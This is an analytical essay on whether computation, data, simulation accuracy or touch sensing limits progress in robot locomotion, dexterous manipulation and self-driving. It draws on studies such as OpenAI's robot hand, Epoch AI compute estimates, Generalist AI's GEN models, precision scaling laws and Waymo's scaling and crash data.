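In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies in simulation for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, then ran them on the real robots. Training took 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card and included rough ground, random pushes and delayed commands. At the card's usual speed of about 8 × 10^13 operations per second, 15 minutes comes to roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP, about a seventh of AlexNet's total.

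Computation no longer limits basic walking much, partly because better methods have reduced the amount needed. Seo and colleagues' method reuses old practice instead of discarding it, and its reward has fewer than ten terms, where earlier ones often had more than twenty. Fast training is still valuable because engineers rarely succeed the first time. They test a policy on the robot, find where the simulator was wrong, correct it and train again.

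The latest methods replace much of the simulator with a learned world model. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, trained a network on data from a physics simulator to predict how the G1 would move. The network generates practice about 65 times faster than the simulator and lets the training procedure calculate how a small change in each action would have changed the reward, instead of estimating this from many random attempts.

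On one H100, a chip for AI data centres, Bohlinger and Peters' system learned to walk to a set standard in 2.5 minutes, 3.8 times faster than Seo and colleagues' method on the same chip. With four chips it took 46 seconds. It needed an eighth as many steps in the physics simulator as Seo and colleagues' method, so the gain on one chip came from the method, not from extra hardware. But Bohlinger and Peters have tested these policies only in simulation, and a world model trained on a simulator's output will usually copy the simulator's errors.

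Walking robots still have clear limits. In Bohlinger and Peters's simulated tests, on ground that varied by only a few centimetres, both methods fell in fewer than 1 percent of 20-second trials. A 1 percent rate would mean a fall about every half hour. Real robots also have worn joints and batteries whose voltage drops under load, which simulators usually leave out. Athletic movements may need more real data. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system called ASAP that records a real G1's attempts at such movements, uses them to correct the simulator, and then trains the policy further. These policies follow commands about speed and direction but don't decide where to go or what to do on arrival.

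A walking policy needs a simulation of only the robot's body and the ground beneath it, not the whole world. Walking therefore counts against Sutton's view that the world is too complex for simulators to supply robots with experience.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI used the same approach on a much harder machine, a five-fingered hand with 24 joints. In 2018 the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 requested positions in a row without dropping it. Epoch AI estimates the training computation at 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 3,000 times the rough figure for humanoid walking.

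The policy achieved a median of 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand. With cameras instead of position markers on the block, the median on the real hand was 11.5. With an eight-sided prism it was 5, even after extra training on that shape, and with a ball the hand never completed more than a few turns. The hand also broke often during the tests.

In 2019 OpenAI moved on to the Rubik's cube. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves. Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy for several months on 64 GPUs and about 29,000 processor cores, which gave it roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice.

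Epoch AI estimates that training for the cube took 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP, only four times its estimate for the block. But the cube network had about 130 times as much simulated practice and layers twice as wide, so the two estimates are probably not comparable.

The new method, automatic domain randomisation, starts training in a single simulated world. The program widens the range of a simulation setting when the policy does well at the edge of that range and narrows it when the policy does badly there. OpenAI tested each policy ten times on the real hand.

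| Training | How the hand sensed the cube's faces | Easier scramble, 15 face turns | Hardest scramble, 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20 percent success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Nearly all scrambled cubes also need fewer turns than the hardest scramble.

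The success rate is low partly because the task is long. The hardest scramble takes 43 successful steps, because the hand must also flip the cube to bring new faces to the top. If every step is equally likely to succeed, a 20 percent success rate means each step works about 96 percent of the time. To finish nine times in ten, the hand would need a per-step success rate of about 99.8 percent, which means about one-fifteenth as many failures per step.

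### Why hands are harder to simulate than legs

A robot hand makes and breaks many brief contacts, while a walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet. A small error in any of the hand's contacts can change whether an object turns, slips or falls. Simulators simplify contact to save time. MuJoCo, the physics program OpenAI used, lets objects overlap slightly. This does little harm in many tasks, but according to *Physical AI* it can let a simulated part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

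Small details of shape can determine whether a simulated object moves realistically. OpenAI modelled a Rubik's cube as 26 rigid pieces, and the cube jammed far too easily when the pieces were perfectly square. It turned properly only after the researchers trimmed 1.4 millimetres off the edges.

Soft objects such as cloth, cables and food need different physics from rigid ones because they change shape as a hand moves them. Simulating them requires measuring how stiff and slippery each real object is, even with better equations.

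Touch is also hard to simulate. The fingertip sensors on OpenAI's robot hand measured the pressure of a fluid, which varied with air pressure and temperature as well as force. Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't model these readings well, so they left them out of the policy's input, and the hand worked without touch, a sense people rely on heavily. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the slow spread of simulated training from legs to hands to poor models of touch sensors and motors.

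Manipulation has no single measure of success. A walking policy can earn reward for keeping to the requested speed and staying upright, but folding a shirt and inserting a plug each need their own reward. A simulator may also count a plug as inserted when it reaches the right depth, even if the real plug would fall out.

Computation can help write the reward formulas that score a robot's behaviour. The 2026 survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes Eureka, a program in which a language model writes these formulas and keeps improving the best ones. Its formulas beat those written by experts in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments. Eureka saves expert labour, but it doesn't make the simulator more accurate.

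### Dexterous skills in 2025 and 2026

According to that survey, simulated practice is still the usual way to train a robot hand to turn objects. *DexSim2Real* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.2 percent on six tasks with real robots, without using real demonstrations. It uses a large pretrained model to assess how realistic the simulation looks and set the randomisation accordingly. The table compares it with older methods on two of the tasks.

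| Method | Pick and place, simulated → real | Stacking, simulated → real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 93.2% → 71.5% | 88.5% → 58.3% |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 94.1% → 78.2% | 85.3% → 65.1% |
| DexSim2Real | 96.8% → 92.3% | 93.1% → 85.7% |

All three methods scored between 93 and 97 percent at picking and placing in simulation, but their failure rates on real robots ranged from about 8 to 28 percent. A high score in simulation is therefore a poor guide to how often the real robot will fail.

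Other projects don't simulate the hardest part of the task. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) used simplified objects to teach a simulated hand how to move its fingers, because screw threads are difficult to model. They then used this skill to collect real-world data, including touch, and trained the final policy on those data. It made more progress at driving screws and fastening nuts than a policy transferred directly from the simulator.

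AI agents can now build simulators too. *Physical AI* describes work by Li and colleagues (2026) in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene and wrote a program to control the robot. The agent's programs completed ten of 18 tasks in simulation, and eight of those ten on real robot arms. If such agents become reliable, computation could replace much of the labour of building simulators, although an agent can't measure an object's friction from a video.

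Researchers can also train a simulator on recordings of the real world. Such models can cover materials that are hard to describe with equations, but their errors build up over long predictions. They also depend on what the recordings contain. A model trained only on successful demonstrations has few examples of objects slipping, so it tends to predict that every action will work. PlayWorld, another system described in *Physical AI*, avoids this by training on data from robots that play with objects and often fail.

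One such system, VLAW (Guo and colleagues, 2026), alternates between using real attempts to improve a video model and training the robot's policy inside that model. It raised the robot's real-world success rate by 39.2 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the real attempts, since training on the successful ones alone did nearly as well. The simulated practice also helped, since VLAW's success rate was 11.6 percent higher than with that simpler training.

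### Does more simulated practice keep reducing real failures?

OpenAI's later tests with the block are the best evidence on how well practice in simulation carries over to real robots. Each score is the average number of turns in a row, out of a possible 50. The three middle rows come from different points in a single training run.

| Training | Score in simulation | Score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
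| Fixed ranges, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic ranges, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer and at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With automatic ranges, more practice kept improving the real score, even when the simulated score was near its maximum. But the policy with fixed ranges, trained for just as long on the same hardware, scored about a fifth as high on the real hand. Extra computation helped much more when it went into new variations of the world than into more practice on the old ones. The last row is weaker evidence, because OpenAI also changed the network and the simulator during the months of training for its best policies.

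The improvement also depended on the particular hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same policy from 2018, its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. They had since modified the hand and its surroundings, and the ranges used in the 2018 simulation apparently no longer covered the real machine.

In more recent experiments by Wei and colleagues (2025), which *Physical AI* summarises, a robot learned to push objects across a table from a mixture of simulated and real examples. Simulated data multiplied the success rate by two to seven when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew as well. Making the simulator's physics more accurate helped more than making its images more realistic. After the gains level off, a laboratory would probably benefit more from an hour of real pushing, or from measuring friction properly, than from another thousand hours in the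 simulator.

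## Is computation what holds back robot manipulation?

Simulators handle contact and soft materials poorly, so most developers of general-purpose manipulation systems now train them mainly on recordings of real movements. A laboratory can't produce these recordings by running more chips, the way it can produce games of StarCraft.

### From pictures and words to movements

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models. Developers take a vision-language model, already trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, and train it further to output movements. Ideally, the robot can then use some of the model's general knowledge. For example, it could pick out a low-calorie drink when asked, even if nobody had ever demonstrated that request.

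*Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, describes a policy of this kind called Lumo-1. Training and use work roughly as follows:

1. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while software records the camera pictures, the positions of the joints and the movements.
2. The network receives the pictures, joint positions and a written instruction from one moment of the recording.
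3. It predicts the person's next movements. Lumo-1 predicts up to 1.33 seconds at a time.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements more probable.
5. On the robot, the policy carries out its predicted movements, receives new pictures and predicts again.

This is imitation learning, the method DeepMind used for AlphaStar's first stage. It needs no reward formula, but the policy can only learn from what people have recorded.

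Vision-language models output words and parts of words, so developers have to represent movements in a similar form. A simple way is to divide the range of each number that describes a movement into 256 intervals and treat each interval as a word. With seven numbers at each of 40 moments, little more than a second of movement takes 280 words, which are slow to generate. Newer systems compress the movements first, or add a smaller network that turns random numbers into a smooth movement in a few steps. Lumo-1 uses a compressed code for most of its training and adds the smaller network afterwards to make the robot respond faster.

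### One percent of the computation

Epoch AI estimated the training computation of 26 manipulation models that developers had tested on real robots. It fitted one trend to the largest of them and another to the largest AI models of any kind. In August 2025 the manipulation trend was at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the general trend at 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest manipulation models used about 1 percent as much computation as the largest AI models overall. The true share could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 5 percent.

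Some individual estimates from the same data are below.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robot hand, Rubik's cube | 2019 | 8.6 × 10^20 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| RT-2, Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence | 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| GR00T N1.5, Nvidia | 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Cosmos-Predict1, adapted for robot control | 2025 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
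| Grok 4, xAI | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |

π0.5 was one of the best-known manipulation policies of 2025, yet it used little more than half as much computation as AlphaStar had six years earlier. Its total was about a hundredth of 1 percent of Grok 4's.

Even this overstates how much computation went into robotics, because Epoch AI counts all the training of every parameter that affects the robot's actions, including those in the vision-language model. π0.5 has the same estimate as its predecessor, π0, so the extra training on robot data was probably small in comparison. In a subset of ten models, the largest robot-specific training run was GR00T N1.5's, at about 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of that model's total. Lumo-1's further training took roughly 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP (7 billion parameters and about 407 billion tokens), part of which was used for ordinary pictures and text.

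The same counting rule makes some older systems look very large. The 2022 system PaLM-SayCan used Google's language model PaLM unchanged as one component, so Epoch AI assigns it PaLM's entire 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. By that measure, the largest manipulation system of 2022 used about as much computation as the leading language models.

The estimates also exclude the computation used to run simulations and produce artificial training data, which can exceed the computation they count. The largest of the Cosmos models that Nvidia used to generate data for GR00T N1 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, some twenty times GR00T N1's own total. Epoch AI also omitted many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their computation closely enough. Gemini Robotics is built on a Gemini model. If that model took as much computation as Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Gemini Robotics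 would have the largest total in the dataset by a factor of six.

Epoch AI searched for larger training runs up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of any. Developers have since trained on far more data, but the most prominent of them, Generalist AI, has not published a FLOP figure. The gap may therefore have narrowed, though the leading language models have grown too.

### What could explain the gap?

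Epoch AI concluded that computation doesn't seem to be holding back robot manipulation. Many of the strongest manipulation systems come from laboratories that train far larger models for other purposes, so these laboratories could presumably have used more computation if it had helped. Epoch AI thinks that scarce data and hardware constraints may be responsible. Its evidence about data comes from public commentary and private correspondence with experts, not from an experiment.

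A shortage of money probably doesn't explain the small training runs. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed and an assumed price of $2 an hour, π0.5's total computation would cost about $100,000, and a well-funded company could easily afford several times that. Money could still limit data collection. At an assumed $20 an hour, 270,000 hours of recordings would cost $5.4 million in labour alone.

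It is also possible that much larger runs would work and nobody has tried them. The laboratories' choices show what their researchers expect, and those expectations could be wrong.

Computation may also be scarce on the robot itself. A policy has to produce movements in a fraction of a second, and very large models respond slowly. Developers might therefore keep their models small, which also keeps training computation low, even though a larger model would make better decisions. Manipulation would then be limited by FLOP/s at run time, and having plenty of chips for training would help little.

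Experiments that change one resource at a time could distinguish between most of these explanations. The table gives the expected results on unfamiliar objects and rooms.

| What holds manipulation back | Larger models, same recordings | More varied recordings, same model and computation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Little gain | Large gain |
| Training computation | Large gain | Little gain |
| Both | Gains that soon stop | Gains that soon stop |
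| Sensors or hands | Little gain | Little gain |

A laboratory could test whether computation is the limit at run time by letting the robot pause before each movement. If a large model did much better than a small one with pauses but not without them, the large model's speed would be the problem. No published experiment covers all of this at large scale, but several cover parts of it.

### What more data and larger models achieved

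The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which summarises earlier scaling studies, reports that performance improves roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations, environments and objects. New environments and objects often improve performance more than further demonstrations in the same conditions. For example, training a policy on a thousand recordings of one mug on one table does little to help it handle other mugs.

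Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, tested this on a real robot with four tasks, including pouring water and fetching a drink from a shelf. For each task they recorded 25 demonstrations with each of 16 kinds of object in each of four environments, or 6,400 demonstrations across all four tasks. A separate program drew a box around the object the robot was meant to use, so the policy only had to learn how to handle the object in the box. Adding kinds of object raised the scores, but by less each time, and the scores approached a ceiling. With this data the robot succeeded about 85 percent of the time in cluttered scenes, with objects and environments that were not in the training data.

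The ceiling is less certain than the gains because it is based on at most 16 kinds of object. Wu and colleagues got much of their result by dividing the work between two programs. Their policy needed only 1,600 demonstrations per task, so in this case a better design partly made up for a lack of data.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy mainly on 20,854 hours of video of people, most of it from head-worn cameras in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated how each wrist and finger moved and converted the motion into commands for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. After this training, the policy learned each test task from 20 or 100 robot demonstrations.

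Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours and measured how well the policy predicted people's hand movements in recordings it had not seen. They fitted this law, where D is the amount of video:

prediction error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D in hours, but the formula then gives a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 with 1,000 hours to about 0.015 with 20,000, and each doubling of the hours lowers it by about 0.002. Like Moore's straight line for speech recognition, this law can't continue forever, since the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

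The robot's average score on five tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and moving fruit with tongs, also rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, for instance 0.4 for just picking up the tongs, so it isn't a success rate. The testers also arranged the objects to match a reference picture before each trial, so the result is little evidence of how the robot would perform in unfamiliar rooms.

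The training curves are more informative than the final scores about whether computation is the limit. With 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, longer training reduced the prediction error at first, but then stopped helping or increased it. With 10,000 hours or more, the error kept falling throughout training. So beyond a certain point, more computation helped only when there was enough data. Zheng and colleagues did not test larger models, which might have made better use of the smaller collections, though overfitting makes that unlikely.

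*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 announcement by the robotics company Generalist AI, reports training models of different sizes on 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better at predicting movements in a task they had not trained on. For models that were large enough, the error after training on a particular task followed a power law in the amount of data used in earlier training.

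Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in speech, where small models stopped learning from extra recordings. The company's result suggests that manipulation needs both data and computation, and that model size becomes the limit once data is plentiful. The company compared its finding to Moravec's paradox, since language models had stopped improving in this way only at much smaller sizes, but that comparison is speculative. The company's chart gives computation relative to the largest model instead of in FLOP, so outsiders can't calculate an exponent for computation.

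Generalist AI's own power law suggests that data still limited robotics, because more data kept reducing the error, although the company declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data". The company was collecting 10,000 new hours of recordings a week and said its systems could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day of training, so they could process a week's new recordings in about four hours. Larger models and repeated training would take longer, but the company could apparently process recordings much faster than people could make them.

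In April 2026 Generalist AI announced a successor, GEN-1, trained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore while working. The model therefore had no robot data until it was trained on a specific task, which required about an hour of robot data. The company reported these success rates.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
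| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gains are large, but the table can't show what caused them, because GEN-1 had more data, more computation, new training methods, practice on the robot and changes to how the model runs. The company chose the tasks and did the testing itself. It acknowledged that some other tasks did not reach 99 percent and that some uses would need a higher success rate. At GEN-1's speed of about 12 seconds a box, a 1 percent failure rate means a failure roughly every 20 minutes.

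These experiments are evidence against the claim that robot manipulation would now improve most from extra computation. A developer with a modern model and a few thousand hours of recordings would probably gain more from new recordings than from extra training. Computation could still matter later, because GEN-0 needed larger models to benefit from its data.

### How much data does precision take?

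Plugging in a cable leaves much less room for error than picking up a shirt. In 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

*The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the need for data grows as a task requires more precision. The researchers trained more than 100 policies in a simulator. In one task, a robot arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, with a clearance that ranged from 10 down to 4 millimetres. At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. Halving the failure rate took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and about 38 times as many at 4 millimetres.

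They then fitted a second law for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log(demonstrations) = m ÷ (clearance − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the success rate. The constant c is the smallest clearance the whole system could ever achieve, 2.35 millimetres for the peg. As the clearance approaches c, the required number of demonstrations grows without limit. With base-2 logarithms, the published constants for the two laws agree and give these figures.

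| Clearance | Demonstrations for 70% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 730 | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 1,700 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 9,400 | about 310,000 |
| 4 mm | about 100,000 | about 28 million |

Xu and colleagues trained on sets of sizes such as 200 and 2,000, so the largest numbers are extrapolations and could be far off, but they still give a sense of the scale of the problem. At 30 seconds each, 28 million real demonstrations of a single task would take nearly 240,000 hours, almost as long as all the recordings used to train GEN-0.

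Adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered the limit c, so the peg alone did not determine it. More data of the same kind could not have lowered it, and presumably neither could more computation. Engineers can also use conventional control programs based on exact geometry and physics, which have long achieved high precision on such tasks without demonstrations.

This experiment used one fixed learning method, and its demonstrations came from programs in the simulator instead of people. The law therefore describes how many demonstrations a robot needs when it learns only by imitation. A robot that also practises and learns from its own failures might need far fewer.

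Xu and colleagues also found that the error in predicting movements did not reliably indicate whether the robot succeeded, so they counted successes instead. Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error and success matched closely, but only on five tasks. The smooth curves for human video and for GEN-0 mostly show prediction error, so they may not carry over to precise tasks, where a tiny error at the wrong moment ruins the attempt.

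### The argument about touch

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. Some train humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which don't record what the hands felt. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Other nerves sense the force in the muscles.

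He also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch instead of reacting afresh at each moment. In September 2025, he predicted that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

If Brooks is right, more computation won't help much. When the recordings lack information that the task requires, a model of any size trained on them can't eliminate the resulting error. Xu and colleagues' wrist camera is a small example of a missing sensor limiting performance.

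Zheng and colleagues' results, published five months after his essay, are a partial answer. Their policy used cameras and joint positions but no touch readings, yet it learned to separate one playing card from a deck. It also folded shirts with 88 percent success after a single robot demonstration and 100 matching human demonstrations. On the bottle-cap task it succeeded only 55 percent of the time, and a typical failure was losing a steady grip on the bottle after removing the cap, which touch sensing might well have prevented.

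Recordings of people using their own hands may also contain some of the benefits of touch indirectly. People wearing Generalist AI's devices can feel what they are handling, so they move quickly and adjust their movements well, even if no sensor records the pressure. People steering a robot remotely usually can't feel the objects, and they move more slowly. But a robot that copies a skilled movement without feeling the object can't tell when the object has started to slip, unless a camera shows it. The numbed woman did eventually light her match, which suggests that touch matters more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible. But she had learned the skill with her sense of touch intact, and she still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

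### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, thinks the main problem is a shortage of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported collection of remotely controlled robot movements amounted to about one year.

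He considered three ways to close the gap and found problems with each. Remote control produces only an hour of data for each hour of work. Simulators work well for walking but not for manipulation. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover exact finger movements from it.

He proposes combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell and can collect data as they work. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. The data is narrow, so it doesn't contradict his figure of one year for more general data.

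Goldberg agrees with Sutton that general learning methods will eventually win, and differs mainly about timing. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, republished by The Robot Report as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he did not expect humanoid robots to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years.

Part of his argument is already out of date. Less than eight months after he gave the figure of one year, GEN-1 had 500,000 hours of data, or about 57 years, although the recordings are of people instead of robots. Zheng and colleagues showed that rough estimates of hand movement from video can be useful, at least when a person wears the camera, but they also needed some cleaner data, including 829 hours with accurate hand tracking.

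The gap is still very large. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven. The time needed therefore depends mostly on how fast the collection rate grows, and Goldberg's calculation assumes a constant rate.

It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. That figure is the time a person would take to read the material, not the amount a robot has to learn. A vision-language-action model can already recognise mugs and interpret instructions before training on any robot data, so it may need much less. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because he considers physical skill harder. Neither side has measured how much robots need. Scaling laws that predicted success in unfamiliar homes would help settle the question, but the published ones mostly predict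 error on recordings or success on a few chosen tasks.

### Tests outside the developers' own laboratories

Developers' success rates are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks, objects and lighting. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve this by having evaluators at seven universities test policies on the same type of robot. The evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two policies on each and judged which did better. Testing this way covers more varied conditions than one laboratory can offer.

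The method ranks policies but doesn't show how often the best one succeeds. The first study compared seven policies in just over 600 paired trials, so each of the 21 possible pairs was compared about 30 times on average, too few to separate policies of similar ability. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that the organisers later began to mark policies that had few trials, including one competing for first place.

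NVIDIA runs a simulated test called RoboLab, whose ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. RoboLab does give success rates. The table shows the results of some lower-ranked policies in three groups of trials.

| Rank | Policy | Success in each group of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Cosmos3-Edge-Policy | 27%, 17%, 15% |
| 18 | π0-FAST | 23%, 9%, 6% |
| 19 | GR00T N1.6 | 10%, 5%, 3% |
| 20 | π0 | 6%, 2%, 0.5% |

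Higher-ranked policies did better, so these figures don't show what the best systems can do. But π0 was among the leading systems when it appeared in October 2024, and its results show how quickly a well-known policy can look weak on someone else's tasks. Wu and colleagues' 85 percent is much higher, but they collected 1,600 demonstrations for each task and did the testing themselves.

The low scores don't closely follow training computation either. GR00T N1.5 used almost ten times as much as π0, yet its successor, the version in the table, scored below π0-FAST. π0-FAST differs from π0 mainly in using a compressed code for movements. It succeeded about four times as often as π0 in the first group, and had 14 successes to π0's one in the last.

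## What does self-driving add?

Driving combines perception and control in the real world, as robot manipulation does, but without the same shortage of recordings. A car with sensors records a demonstration whenever someone drives it, as well as how everyone nearby drives. A car is also simple to control, since the driver only steers, accelerates and brakes. It normally touches nothing but the road, so a simulator can mostly ignore the kinds of contact that are hard to simulate for robot hands. If scarce data and contact hold manipulation back, extra computation should help more in driving.

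### Waymo's scaling study

The most detailed evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. It trained 84 transformers with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters.

Other software first turned the sensor readings into the positions and speeds of road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The models received this data instead of camera pictures. Given five seconds of it, a model had to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It gave a probability to each possible small movement, much as a language model does when predicting text.

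For each of seven computation budgets, Baniodeh and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss. The budgets probably ran from about 10^18 FLOP to a little over 10^20, roughly what OpenAI used to teach its robot hand to turn a block. The best sizes followed these rules:

best number of parameters ∝ computation^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ computation^0.44

As computation increases, model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data on a logarithmic scale. With ten times the computation, a developer should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples.

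A thousand times the computation would require about 21 times the data. If that meant 21 times the miles in this dataset, the total would be roughly 117 million. Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to reach that total in about seven months. No manipulation company can collect robot data at anything like that rate. But the study used only human driving, and a model trained on its own driving could learn to repeat its own mistakes. Recordings of other road users avoid this problem. In a smaller experiment, Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles recorded from other road users were as useful for training a model to drive Waymo's car as two or three miles of demonstrations.

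The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, so they needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to see enough unusual ones. Small models are convenient in a car because they respond quickly.

The loss fell smoothly as computation grew, but the gains shrank faster than a simple power law predicts. A power law plus a constant fitted much better. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell where the constant came from. It could be irreducible error, because people's driving is partly unpredictable, or it could come from the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, or details missing from the description of the scene.

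### Predicting driving and actually driving

A model that predicts recorded driving well may still drive badly. In an open-loop test, the model predicts what the human driver did next, and its mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car. If it drifts half a metre to the left, its next decision starts from there, and it may soon be in a position that never appears in the training data.

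To test this, Baniodeh and colleagues gave their models a route and briefly trained them to plan only for Waymo's car. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, and a formula chose one for the simulated car to follow. A 30-second trial counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

Failures decreased as training computation grew, along a curve similar to the one for prediction. Several earlier studies had found that better prediction often did not bring better driving, but they compared models of different designs. Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of a single design, so differences in design do not confound their comparison. They warn that their range of computation is too small to establish a power law for failures. The measure also combines safety with similarity to human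 driving, so a car that drove safely but faster than the human would fail.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Closed-loop scores also followed a curved power law in the amount of data, but a model trained by imitation approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's dataset had nearly 60 million half-minute segments, so the plateau may reflect that model and simulator more than driving in general.

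### Crashes on city streets

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
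| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169.

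Waymo has an interest in the result, but independent researchers reached a similar one with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reports a comparison of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 with human driving in the same places. The researchers excluded duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for most people to report. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

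The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so these figures don't show that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its comparison also covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven few miles on freeways.

### Closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and the company paused freeway rides. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June to correct the software, after at least 13 such incidents. Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

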